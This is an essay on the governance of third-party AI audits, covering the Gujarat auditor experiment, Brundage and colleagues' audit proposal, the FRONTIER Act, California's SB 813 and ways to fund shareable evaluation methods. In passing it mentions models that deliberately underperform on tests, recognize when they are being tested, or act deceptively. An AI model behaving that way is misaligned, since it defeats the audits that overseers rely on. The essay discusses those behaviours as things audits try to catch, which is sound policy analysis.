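In August 2019 the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed NSS Labs' complaint but allowed the company to amend it. In its *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, the court reasoned that the standard was voluntary and had a plausible benefit, and that NSS Labs was still testing without giving notice. NSS Labs had not shown how much of the market the defendants controlled, and one of them, ESET, had voted against the standard. The court did not decide whether advance notice makes tests better or worse. NSS Labs filed an amended complaint, then dropped the case the day before its next response was due, according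 to Symantec's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini. The company closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic.

CrowdStrike had good reason to want to see the setup before publication, because a vendor can quickly tell if a tester has left a feature off. NSS Labs also had good reason to hide its attacks, the same one AI testers have for hiding their test items. A standard could address both concerns by requiring testers to show vendors the configuration before the test and the attacks afterwards.

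### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who took readings on three visits and reported them in a standard format. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

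They randomly put about half of the factories under the new system, which changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Other factories paid about 24,000 on average, which was probably too little to cover the cost of taking the readings.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
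4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from using better auditors. Pollution from the factories under the new system also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

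The repeat measurements were informative only because both teams measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same technology. If the second team had sampled a different chimney or used a different instrument, a gap between the readings might have reflected only the difference in method. Pollution could also change between visits, so the researchers judged auditors on their average gap over many readings. Re-performing AI audits would likewise depend on reproducible procedures, which Brundage and colleagues want wherever feasible.

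The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the repeat measurements, because every factory under the new system had the same reforms. Only the bonus for accuracy started later, in the second year. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the bonus helped, but it does not come from random assignment. They also argue that the reforms reinforce each other. For instance, if factories still chose their auditors, an auditor could profit from a reputation for leniency despite occasional checks. Testing every combination of the four reforms would have required 16 groups of only about 30 factories each.

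Auditors under the old system used the same standard procedure, and more than a quarter of their readings were still false passes. So a shared procedure is not enough to keep auditors honest when the factory pays them and nobody repeats their work. It is uncertain whether the new system would work as well for AI. Two teams can agree more easily on how to measure sulfur dioxide than on how to judge whether a model is deceptive. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign, whereas few organizations can test the most advanced models.

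The evidence on who should appoint auditors is weaker outside Gujarat. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine audit systems and found that public bodies tend to be more involved where the risks are greater. The comparison does not measure which systems work best, but it shows that different organizations can do different parts of an audit. In cybersecurity audits of nuclear plants, for example, private and public bodies both help develop the methods, but public bodies judge the results.

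### Which parts to open

The cases favor opening different parts of a method, and several of them favor keeping something back until the test is over.

| Case | Better open | Better withheld until after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | The model, its result for each deal, and reasons for any adjustment | No clear case |
| Volkswagen | The emissions limit and the way of measuring | The exact route |
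| NSS Labs | The setup, shown to the vendor before publication | The attacks |
| Gujarat | The measuring procedure and the formula for auditors' pay | Which readings the second team will repeat |
| Lizzeri's model | Scores as well as pass marks | Not covered |

Openness is hardest to defend for credit ratings, because issuers gamed the scoring model itself and could choose which assets went into the pool. There were no test items to hide. The agencies could have kept the model secret, but investors would then have had even less chance of discovering the adjustments. They could also have corrected the model whenever issuers found a weakness in it. Witt warned that publication makes this harder, because everyone can immediately see what a change implies for existing ratings. An AI certifier that publishes its scoring rule will face the same difficulty whenever it finds that certified companies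 have learned to exploit it.

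## What current audit proposals say about methods

Designers of an AI audit system must decide who sets the criteria, who chooses the methods, who may inspect them, how much the public sees and who owns improvements to the methods. The proposals and laws of 2026 contain detailed rules on inspection and publication but almost none on ownership, which is mostly left to contracts between developers and auditors.

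### The exemption for an auditor's own techniques

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to apply predefined criteria for what counts as sufficient evidence of safety. Auditors could take these from regulations, international standards, industry practice and the company's own commitments, and experts would fill the gaps. No generally accepted set of criteria is detailed enough yet. Within the criteria, auditors would choose their own methods, including which metrics to use, how to elicit a model's capabilities, and what counts as success or failure.

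An auditor who decides what counts as passing is partly writing the criteria. If a criterion requires strong protection against misuse, for example, one auditor might pass a model that blocks 80% of attack prompts while another insists on 95%. The result then depends on how each auditor defines "strong."

In exchange for this freedom, auditors would have to record their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasons for important judgments in enough detail for another auditor or an overseer to repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues also recommend pre-registration, in which the auditor writes down the questions, metrics and criteria for success before seeing any results. In their passage on audit reports, they say other auditors with the full report and the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps, but they exempt "evaluation techniques that are unique to the auditor."

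Brundage and colleagues do not explain the exception there. Contamination and dangerous knowledge are unlikely to be the main reasons for it, because they deal with both separately. For instance, they want developers to promise not to keep test inputs or train on them, and they treat biosecurity answer keys as confidential. Both reasons would also apply to techniques that many auditors share. Only a unique technique gives its owner an advantage over competitors, so the exception mostly protects the auditor's income.

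Under this exemption, a firm could withhold a program that writes attack prompts, a model that grades the answers, or a way of detecting when a model deliberately underperforms. It could even withhold a simple scoring formula that nobody else uses. The wording also rewards secrecy, because a technique stays unique as long as its owner keeps others from learning it.

Keeping a technique private does more harm the more an audit's conclusion depends on it. Suppose an auditor reports that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, mainly because the auditor used a private technique to look for hidden skills and found none. A second auditor could repeat the interviews, read the same logs and run every public test, but could not check the central claim.

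Brundage and colleagues appear to let an auditor hide a unique technique from its rivals but not from the body that supervises it. In a footnote on auditors' freedom to choose their methods, they add that this freedom should come with "transparency to oversight bodies about methods," and they make no exception for unique ones. No such body exists yet, so if auditors adopted the exemption today, nobody outside the auditing firm could examine the technique.

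Miles Brundage, the paper's corresponding author, works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. AIUC helped fund AVERI, and two of the paper's many authors are from AIUC, including its co-founder Rajiv Dattani. The exemption would suit AIUC, whose certificates depend on a private library of attack scenarios. These ties don't show that AIUC influenced the wording, and the other authors include people from METR and UL Solutions, whose interests differ. But Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and readers of an audit proposal have the same reason to want its authors' relationships disclosed.

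### An overseer for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues model their overseer on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The PCAOB sets standards for the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets, inspects their work and punishes serious failures.

The AI version would be a nonprofit that drafts standards for auditors, subject to final government approval. It could also accredit auditors, fine them and revoke their accreditation. As a private body, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI developers for staff. Several governments could appoint and remove board members so that no single government controls it. Many board members would also come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

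The overseer could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with equivalent access to the developer. If the first auditor used a unique technique, the overseer would also have to show that technique to the second auditor, who is probably a competitor, or employ staff who could run it.

The overseer could also test a technique without learning how it works, by giving the auditor a mix of sound models and models with known faults and checking which faults it finds. The test would need a fair number of models, because an auditor that found all of 20 planted faults could still have a true miss rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The planted faults would also have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what the real ones look like.

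Until an overseer exists, Brundage and colleagues want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on audit quality. One of their measures of quality is how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Frequent disagreement would reveal a problem without exposing anyone's methods, but agreement would be less informative because two auditors can miss the same problem.

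### AEF-1 and the terms of an assessment

The AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard, AEF-1, for agreements between developers and outside evaluators. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and constraints on publication. Evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their pay should not depend on the result. They should also be free to choose their methods.

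These disclosures help a reader judge how far a developer could influence the report, as METR's account of Anthropic's redactions did in November. But an evaluator could disclose all of its terms and still run a poor test. AEF-1 is a useful minimum for the relationship between developer and evaluator, but outsiders would need other information to assess the method.

Evaluators and developers can adopt a standard of this kind without waiting for a law. OpenAI has already published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing. If most evaluators insisted on similar terms, a developer would find it harder to find one that accepted worse terms.

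### Which proposals have become law

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July. It would require "large" developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. "Very large" developers would also need an independent verification organization (IVO) to assess whether their frameworks are good enough. Only the IVO would need a federal license. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

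An earlier discussion draft would have used licensed IVOs more widely. According to a summary from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, large developers would have needed an IVO to check both their compliance and whether their frameworks were adequate. The government could have revoked an IVO's license for using obsolete methods, and the bill keeps that power.

California has passed its own IVO law, SB 813, although LawAI reported that the bill had failed. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version that would have helped developers whose models had been certified by a state-approved private body. In a lawsuit, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff could show otherwise. Legislators removed that provision, the most contested part of the bill, and the governor signed the rest on September 9. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's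 *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire an IVO, and an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it. A state agency has until January 2028 to write the rules.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a companion law, AB 1405, that creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from auditing AI. Illinois' SB 315 requires yearly audits and sets rules on access, record-keeping and publication. Virginia has only ordered a study of independent verification organizations (IVOs), which could lead to a licensing bill in 2027.

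Connecticut's IVO pilot is voluntary, like California's scheme. A developer whose product passes gets a seal and some help in court, according to Fathom, the nonprofit that has done most to promote the IVO model. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and advise whether to make it permanent.

The federal bill could limit further experiments of this kind. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the bill would stop states from passing new laws on third-party audits of the most advanced developers.

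In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits the developers that sign it to using qualified independent evaluators for models that pose the gravest risks. A developer is exempt if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has gone through the process, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. If a few firms keep the best methods to themselves, fewer evaluators will be qualified and more developers will be able to use the second exemption.

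The three fullest texts compare as follows:

| | Brundage and colleagues | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | Regulators, standards bodies, companies and experts | Congress sets a general test, the Commerce Department adds minimum requirements | A state agency sets criteria for IVOs |
| Who chooses the methods | The auditor | The IVO, subject to approval | The IVO, which describes them in its application |
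| Who may inspect them | An overseer, and other auditors except for unique techniques | The Commerce Department and the Attorney General | The state agency, though IVOs may redact later reports |
| What the public sees | A summary or redacted report | A summary and a redacted report | The criteria for IVOs |
| Who owns improvements | No provision | No provision | No provision |

### Who decides what is safe enough

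Supporters of IVOs usually describe a simple division of labor in which the government sets the goal and private experts work out how to measure it. In the FRONTIER Act, the goal is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

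Without further limits, this goal would let an IVO's method for estimating benefits largely determine how safe a model had to be. An IVO that expects a model to bring $100 billion of benefits could accept ten times as much expected harm as one that expects $10 billion. Both estimates would be hard to check, and a developer would prefer the more optimistic IVO. The Commerce Department could narrow the range of estimates through its minimum requirements for assessments.

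California's agency will publish criteria for deciding which auditors qualify as IVOs, such as expertise and conflicts of interest. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An earlier draft also directed the state to develop standards for assessing AI systems, but the final version lists requirements only for the assessors. Each IVO will therefore have considerable freedom to choose the criteria it applies to a model, although the working groups may identify standards it could use.

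Accounts of Connecticut's pilot differ on what the IVOs will check. According to Fathom, the state sets safety goals and the IVOs develop the technical criteria. The Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) summary of the original bill describes a program to ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, and the Assembly calls the enacted provisions substantially similar. Checking compliance with existing law would give the IVOs less room to set their own criteria than Fathom's description suggests.

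### Who may see the method

An applicant for a federal IVO license would have to give the Commerce Department a plan listing its "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies." The plan would also explain how the applicant would keep these up to date, which subcontractors it would use, and how qualified its staff were. The department could issue a license only after finding every element adequate, and could convene expert panels for advice.

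A licensed IVO would report at least every six months, including on the methods it used. The Commerce Department and the Attorney General could ask for the unredacted report and its supporting materials, which the IVO would have to keep for at least five years. These provisions do not exempt unique techniques. An IVO could still argue that the software behind a test is not supporting material, but it would have described that software in its license application. Subcontractors would have the same duties, so an IVO could not keep a technique from the government by hiring another firm to run it.

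The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to soften the findings before officials see them. But the developer would also learn what methods the IVO used, so the IVO would need to describe its tests without revealing items it planned to reuse.

The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This is close to the re-performance that Brundage and colleagues propose, but the bill does not require a different IVO to do the work or, if one does, require the first IVO to share its methods. If a second IVO used its own methods and reached a different conclusion, the department would not know whether one of them had made a mistake or the two had measured different things.

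Lawsuits sometimes expose weak methods, because the parties can demand each other's documents. The bill would largely prevent this. A licensed IVO could not be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal. Brundage and colleagues point out that protection from lawsuits may persuade small firms to assess dangerous models. The bill's protection would also leave nearly all the work of finding poor methods to the Commerce Department.

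California's agency will also see each applicant's benchmarks and methods, but may have trouble following later changes. SB 813 requires every IVO to send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report summarizing its methods and any changes to its application. The IVO may redact the report to protect trade secrets, and SB 813 makes no exception for the agency's copy. The IVO must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the law does not expressly give the agency a right to see it. An IVO could therefore disclose its method when it applies and withhold every later revision as a trade secret. The agency could avoid this by requiring full disclosure of changes when it writes its rules for suspending IVOs.

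### What the public would see

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have 30 days to publish a summary of its IVO's findings and a redacted copy of the report. The redactions could protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, personal privacy and the developer's own methods of preventing risk. The published version would have to describe what kind of information had been removed and why.

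The bill's rules for the developer's own publications mention only the developer's trade secrets, but its rules for IVO reports refer to trade secrets without specifying whose. An IVO could therefore probably have its methods redacted. However, the developer publishes the report, and the bill gives the IVO no explicit right to add or remove a redaction. The developer could cite the IVO's secrets to hide an embarrassing passage, or leave in a description that the IVO wanted to keep from its competitors.

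Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as excessive, and the Commerce Department would have 30 days to rule. Researchers, customers and rival auditors would have no right to challenge redactions. They also couldn't get the redacted material through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts IVO reports and their supporting materials.

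The provisions on the yearly compliance audit conflict. One clause allows the Commerce Department and the Attorney General to see only a redacted report, but another requires the developer to send the department an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Compliance auditors would not need a license, so the department would also have no plan of their methods on file. Until Congress or the department resolves the conflict, it is unclear how closely officials could check these audits.

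Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor confirm that the public summary is fair, and that disputes over redaction go to arbitration, or to a standards body once one exists. This could give the auditor a way to object to a developer's redactions, which the FRONTIER Act does not provide.

### Who owns an improvement

Auditors will often improve their methods while working with a developer, and the two may disagree about who owns the improvements. Suppose an IVO working inside one company finds that it can tell from a certain kind of log when a model has recognized a test, and it wants to look for the same sign at other companies. The first company may argue that the discovery rests on its confidential information. The FRONTIER Act lets developers impose confidentiality terms that are "narrowly tailored" to protect their trade secrets, but it has no rule for separating those secrets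 from what the auditor has learned about testing.

The developer's engineers may also improve the auditor's method, as OpenAI's staff did when they found the flaw in ARC Prize's software. If a developer's engineers rewrite part of an IVO's testing software, the developer would normally own the copyright in the new code. The IVO could write its own version of the same idea, unless it had promised to keep the idea confidential. A contract could let the auditor reuse any general improvement that reveals nothing about the developer's models.

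The Commerce Department would know the methods of every licensed IVO. It might learn that one firm's technique finds twice as many faults as the others and want to make it a minimum requirement. But the bill tells the department to protect trade secrets, and publishing the technique would take away its owner's advantage. The department could end up knowing which method was best while other IVOs continued to use worse ones. It could pay the owner for a license or require all IVOs to reach the same detection rate by any method, but the bill provides no money for licenses and no process for setting a required rate.

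The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and programs for Congress, to report every year on barriers to entry in the market for IVOs. If new firms could not get a license without techniques that existing firms kept secret, those reports could reveal the problem.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord in which some of the largest AI companies promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check them. Internal teams would deal with the risks they found, and an independent committee of each company's board would oversee the findings and the response.

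Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves a serious gap because it does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it was checking, or agree on a scope so narrow that the main risks fell outside it.

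A note with Desai's article discloses that her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance. Her remedies include accreditation where appropriate and minimum qualifications for assessors, which would help an established firm against newcomers. Her objection is still sound, because a promise to use an outside auditor means little if anyone can be one. Both AIUC and a two-person firm with a secret test could meet the accord's terms as she describes them.

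She also wants assessors to use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. These demands would fit the FRONTIER Act's licensing system fairly well, but she does not discuss how detailed an explanation should be. A firm could say that it simulates attacks on an agent but not give enough detail for anyone to repeat the test.

### Whether competition would improve the methods

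Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it would not write a single testing method into law. Competing IVOs could improve their methods as the technology changed, and the government could revoke the license of any whose work proved unreliable. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly expects the bill to use specialists' expertise and "competitive incentives."

There are strong reasons not to fix a method in law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A method that Congress chose this year could be useless by the time the first audits began. Several firms trying different approaches would also be less likely to all make the same mistake.

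LawAI objects to letting developers choose and pay their IVOs, because competition then rewards IVOs for giving developers what they want. The FRONTIER Act's rules for compliance audits and California's law both forbid payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues think such a ban is necessary but not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favorable report to win it more work. They wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but the FRONTIER Act and California's law still let the developer pay.

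Under Fathom's proposal, an IVO that is too lenient could lose its license. How well this works depends on how soon the government notices the leniency. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lenient IVO has three clients, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe that a stricter IVO would have prevented. The chance of five years passing without such a catastrophe is about 86% (0.99 to the power of 15), so a government that waited for one would usually have no reason to act in that time.

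The bill also requires the Commerce Department to revoke an IVO's license if a model the IVO verified lacks acceptable protection against catastrophe. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out. This would discourage leniency, but it might also lead an IVO to list every conceivable weakness as a future defense. To enforce the rule, the department would need people able to find faults that the IVO had missed, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for doing so little to set up the office that would employ them.

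LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital on the accuracy of their assessments. An insurer that covered large losses would have a much stronger reason than an IVO to want a strict test, though its prices would be hard to set because catastrophes are rare. Insurance would not make the tests easier to inspect. An insurer that was unusually good at telling safe models from dangerous ones could charge safe developers less and leave the dangerous ones to its competitors, and it would lose that advantage if it published its method.

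## Paying for methods that everyone can use

An auditor or insurer that would lose its advantage by publishing a method will probably keep it secret unless somebody covers the loss or shares the development cost. Taxpayers, developers and the auditor's customers could each do this, on different terms.

### Public bodies that build tests themselves

The UK AI Security Institute put its budget at about £66 million a year in 2025, and part of that money pays for Inspect, its free testing software. The license lets anyone use and change the code, even in a product they sell. Apollo Research adopted Inspect in 2024.

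Test items need a different arrangement because they become less useful once published. In a July 2026 road map, NIST (2026) describes a program called AI Technology Evaluation, in which organizations give NIST a private dataset and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer models, NIST tests them, and the public sees the scores but not the data. Each organization contributes data instead of money and learns how well leading models handle its own problem.

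The program started with results from a single model on three tests, which covered quantum dots, genomics and video events. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. It will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. Like ARC Prize, NIST may be unable to run the most valuable models on its own computers, where its data would be safest.

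Public provision also depends on the government of the day. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT, the institute's parent department. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, the institute is moving to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, said such a reorganization takes 12 months, or about three generations of the most advanced models. If the institute dropped Inspect, outsiders could maintain the published code but not the institute's secret test items.

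Governments also struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research center that would develop evaluation methods for the US Commerce Department. The center could compete for staff better than an ordinary government office, though it would still need federal money every year.

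### Grants and who owns the results

A government can instead pay others to develop methods and attach conditions to the money. The UK announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund in September 2025. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) says the fund will support research, prototypes, pilot projects and new methods, with a focus on highly capable AI systems. If each cost between £500,000 and £750,000, the fund could pay for about 14 to 22 projects.

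It is uncertain whether the fund has survived the change of government. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* reported that applications would open in spring 2026. In a March answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister still described the fund as being set up by the government. The OECD's database listed it as active in late July, but the entry gives its starting year as 2023, two years before it was announced.

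The best evidence that the fund survived is techUK's *One year on* (2026), the program for an event on September 28. It lists a session on what the fund should prioritize "as it opens for applications." It also says that a new Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, will deliver on the fund's objectives. The government may therefore have kept the fund, or it may be handing the job to the laboratory, but the first round was months late either way.

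Neither the OECD's description nor the minister's answer includes conditions on who will own the results, but another British grant does. Innovate UK, a government funding agency, offers at least £4.5 million through *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* for benchmarks in health, life sciences and advanced materials. Each winner must release an open benchmark dataset, the rules for using it and software that third parties can run. The open benchmark is a sample of a full dataset, which the winner may charge for. Innovate UK will not support projects that "do not result in defensible foreground IP," meaning rights the firm can protect in what the project creates.

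Under these terms, the public gets a usable test and the firm keeps something to sell. The firm needs income from sales because the grant covers at most 70% of a small company's costs and 50% of a large one's. On a £750,000 project, a small company would have to find at least £225,000 elsewhere.

The open benchmarks may not stay useful for long. Projects must end by August 2027, so the grant cannot pay for new items after models have trained on the released ones. Innovate UK also wants the full datasets to be used in training new models. A developer that buys a full dataset will train on data very similar to the open test, and its score may rise more than its general ability.

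The *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* (2026), also British, offers larger subsidies for open projects. It pays up to 100% of the cost if the creator gives up commercial use and offers broad, open access, but ordinarily up to 50% for a commercial project. If each method costs £600,000, the government could spend that amount on one open method or on half the cost of two commercial ones. Funding the two commercial methods is better only if the second is worth more than what people lose by having to pay for access to both.

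### Members' fees

AI companies can also pool their own money, as members of the MLCommons consortium do. A shared fund can publish its criteria and software while keeping test items secret, even from its members. Yearly fees can also pay for new items, which a one-off grant cannot.

The biggest contributors could gain too much influence. Suppose five large developers each pay £2 million a year and 40 small testing firms each pay £25,000. The developers supply £10 million of the fund's £11 million. If one of them dislikes its score and leaves, the fund loses 18% of its income, whereas losing ten testing firms would cost it about 2%. Binding commitments for several years would reduce that threat, but giving each member one vote would not remove it.

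An outside manager would also help keep such a fund independent of its contributors. Tech Policy Press recommends this separation, partly because competitors who pool money can run into antitrust trouble. It cites the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute initially managed independently.

### The clearinghouse proposal

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed that Congress create a federal clearinghouse between developers and auditors. Developers that opted in would pay a fee, and the clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. The Gujarat experiment, which combined assigned auditors and central payment with other reforms, suggests that this arrangement could make auditors more honest. A new firm with a good method could also get work before it was well known.

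The clearinghouse's most obvious weakness is that developers could refuse to join. Those that expected a bad result would have the most reason to stay out, unless customers, insurers or government buyers insisted on its audits. Neutral assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. If only three firms could test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology and one had a conflict of interest, the clearinghouse would have only two left.

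Politics could also weaken a federal clearinghouse. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and it wants Congress to ensure that agencies can still oversee private auditors. The clearinghouse would be open to some of the same pressure.

Assigning auditors neutrally would make them more independent but would not by itself make their methods public. A clearinghouse that assigns the work could also require every accredited auditor to publish its tools after a fixed period. Auditors might accept this requirement in return for steady income, and it could cost less than buying the tools one at a time.

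### Buying a method and publishing it

A government could also let a firm develop a method privately, then buy it and release it. In *Patent Buyouts* (1998), the economist Michael Kremer proposed an auction to set the price. Companies bid for a patent, which reveals how much it is worth to a private owner. The government pays the inventor more than that, because inventions are usually worth more to society than to their owners, and then lets everyone use the invention. To give companies a reason to bid honestly, it sells a few patents, chosen at random, to the highest bidder.

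Suppose the bids suggest that a technique for bringing out a model's hidden skills is worth £1 million to a testing firm. If the government thinks the technique is worth twice as much to society, it pays £2 million, and every auditor can then use the technique.

Bidders can read a patent, but they can't value a secret method without seeing it. One of Kremer's examples suggests a solution. In 1839 the French government bought Louis Daguerre's photographic process in exchange for pensions, after the physicist François Arago had examined it in confidence and vouched for it. France then published the process, and other people quickly improved it. A public institute could likewise examine a secret evaluation method in confidence, by testing it on models with known faults. Daguerre's agent had obtained a patent in England, so photographers there still had to pay. The buyer of an AI method should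 therefore make sure that the purchase covers every country.

Kremer's auction might work badly with few testing firms. The seller could persuade friendly firms to bid too much, since they would rarely have to pay. A developer might bid for a test on which its models do badly, hoping to suppress it. Buyouts are also unsuitable for test items that are still in use, because publication would destroy most of their value.

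### Releasing test items after a year

A firm can sell access to ordinary test items while they are new and publish them later. Suppose a firm keeps 400 private items in use. At the start of each quarter, it adds 100 new items and publishes the 100 that have been in use for 12 months. If a developer buys a test in January 2027, just after that quarter's change, every item in it will be public by the end of January 2028.

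| Date | What the firm can sell this developer | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | A test on 400 private items | The scoring rule, the software and all retired items |
| April 2027 | A retest with 100 items the developer has not seen | 100 items from the January test |
| July 2027 | A retest with 200 unseen items | 200 items from the January test |
| October 2027 | A retest with 300 unseen items | 300 items from the January test |
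| January 2028 | A retest with 400 unseen items | All 400 items from the January test |

If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer could have kept the January prompts and trained on them. The firm should therefore report the April retest score on the 100 new items separately. For a model that solves 60% of the items, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points on those 100, compared with about 5 points on all 400. A developer that retests every quarter gets frequent results, but each is based on few new items.

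Outsiders can check the published items for wrong answers. The many errors in FrontierMath show why this is useful. If the firm also publishes the model's responses, outsiders can recalculate the model's score on each batch. Publishing a hash of each batch when it enters use would also let them confirm that no items were substituted later.

A customer who relied on the January score would get little protection, because the model would probably be out of date before outsiders finished checking. The check would be more useful to later customers, who could see from it whether the firm writes sound test items.

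If each new item costs £800, writing 400 a year costs £320,000. With £180,000 of other costs and a price of £15,000 a test, the firm must sell 34 tests a year to break even. If it sells 40, it makes a profit of £100,000. It could raise that profit to £420,000 by writing no new items, and customers of a wholly secret test might not notice for some time. Under the release schedule, everyone would notice within a year because the firm would run out of old items to publish.

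Published items also show how the firm writes them. If it writes new items from the same templates, developers can practice on the old ones, and competitors can imitate them. The firm would then have to invent new kinds of task, which costs more than varying old ones. A grant could cover the extra cost if the firm agrees to release its items earlier.

### Deposit and inspection

Some test material is too dangerous to publish, however old it is. Its owner could deposit a copy with a trusted body, much as software suppliers leave source code with a third party so that customers can get it if the supplier fails. The contract would specify when the trusted body could use the copy, for example if the testing firm closed, as NSS Labs did in 2020, or if a regulator ordered a second audit. NIST's program is similar, except that NIST runs the tests routinely.

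Storage is cheap enough that the testing firm or its clients can pay for it. The firm must deposit each revision, because nobody can reproduce this quarter's result with last year's attack prompts. The firm might leave out an important part of the method, so the trusted body should occasionally run the deposited version and compare its results with the firm's. A body that holds ten firms' secrets is also a more attractive target for thieves than any one of the firms.

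An accreditor can examine a method without taking possession of it. The law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on each inspection of an American auditor, and it issues more than 150 reports a year, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Fees from listed companies and brokers pay most of the PCAOB's costs. An AI accreditor could also report how many faults each auditor missed without describing the auditor's technique. The FRONTIER Act's licensing system would let the Commerce Department see methods but does not provide for such reports.

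Inspection helps customers avoid poor auditors, but a poor auditor learns little from it about how the best one works. The inspector can also become more lenient. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post raises the question of whether the PCAOB's new board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission above it, is trying to dilute the findings about the largest firms. Outsiders can at least ask this because the inspection reports are public. They could better judge whether an AI accreditor had become lenient if it published, along with each verdict, the number and type of faults behind it.

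### Which tests public bodies should write

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, propose choosing the developer of each test in two steps. They would first identify who has the expertise, money, security clearance and access to models that the work requires, then choose among those candidates by speed, independence and whether a public body could tell if the test was bad.

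They think public institutes should develop tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. This work may require classified information and deep access to the model, and a mistake could harm many people. But they do not want governments to take over every biology test. Researchers can test whether a model helps novices use public information by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. That requires biologists but usually no security clearance, so they recommend paying several outside groups to develop such tests, and perhaps requiring AI companies to develop some too. They recommend the same for tests of a model's cyberattack skills that need no access to its inner workings.

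Some of the researchers work at Apollo Research and SecureBio, which could receive such grants, and another works at the UK institute, but their reasons are still persuasive. Several teams are more likely than one to try different approaches, and they can check one another's results. If a government wrote every test itself, all of its testing would depend on one institute at a time when some governments are cutting spending.

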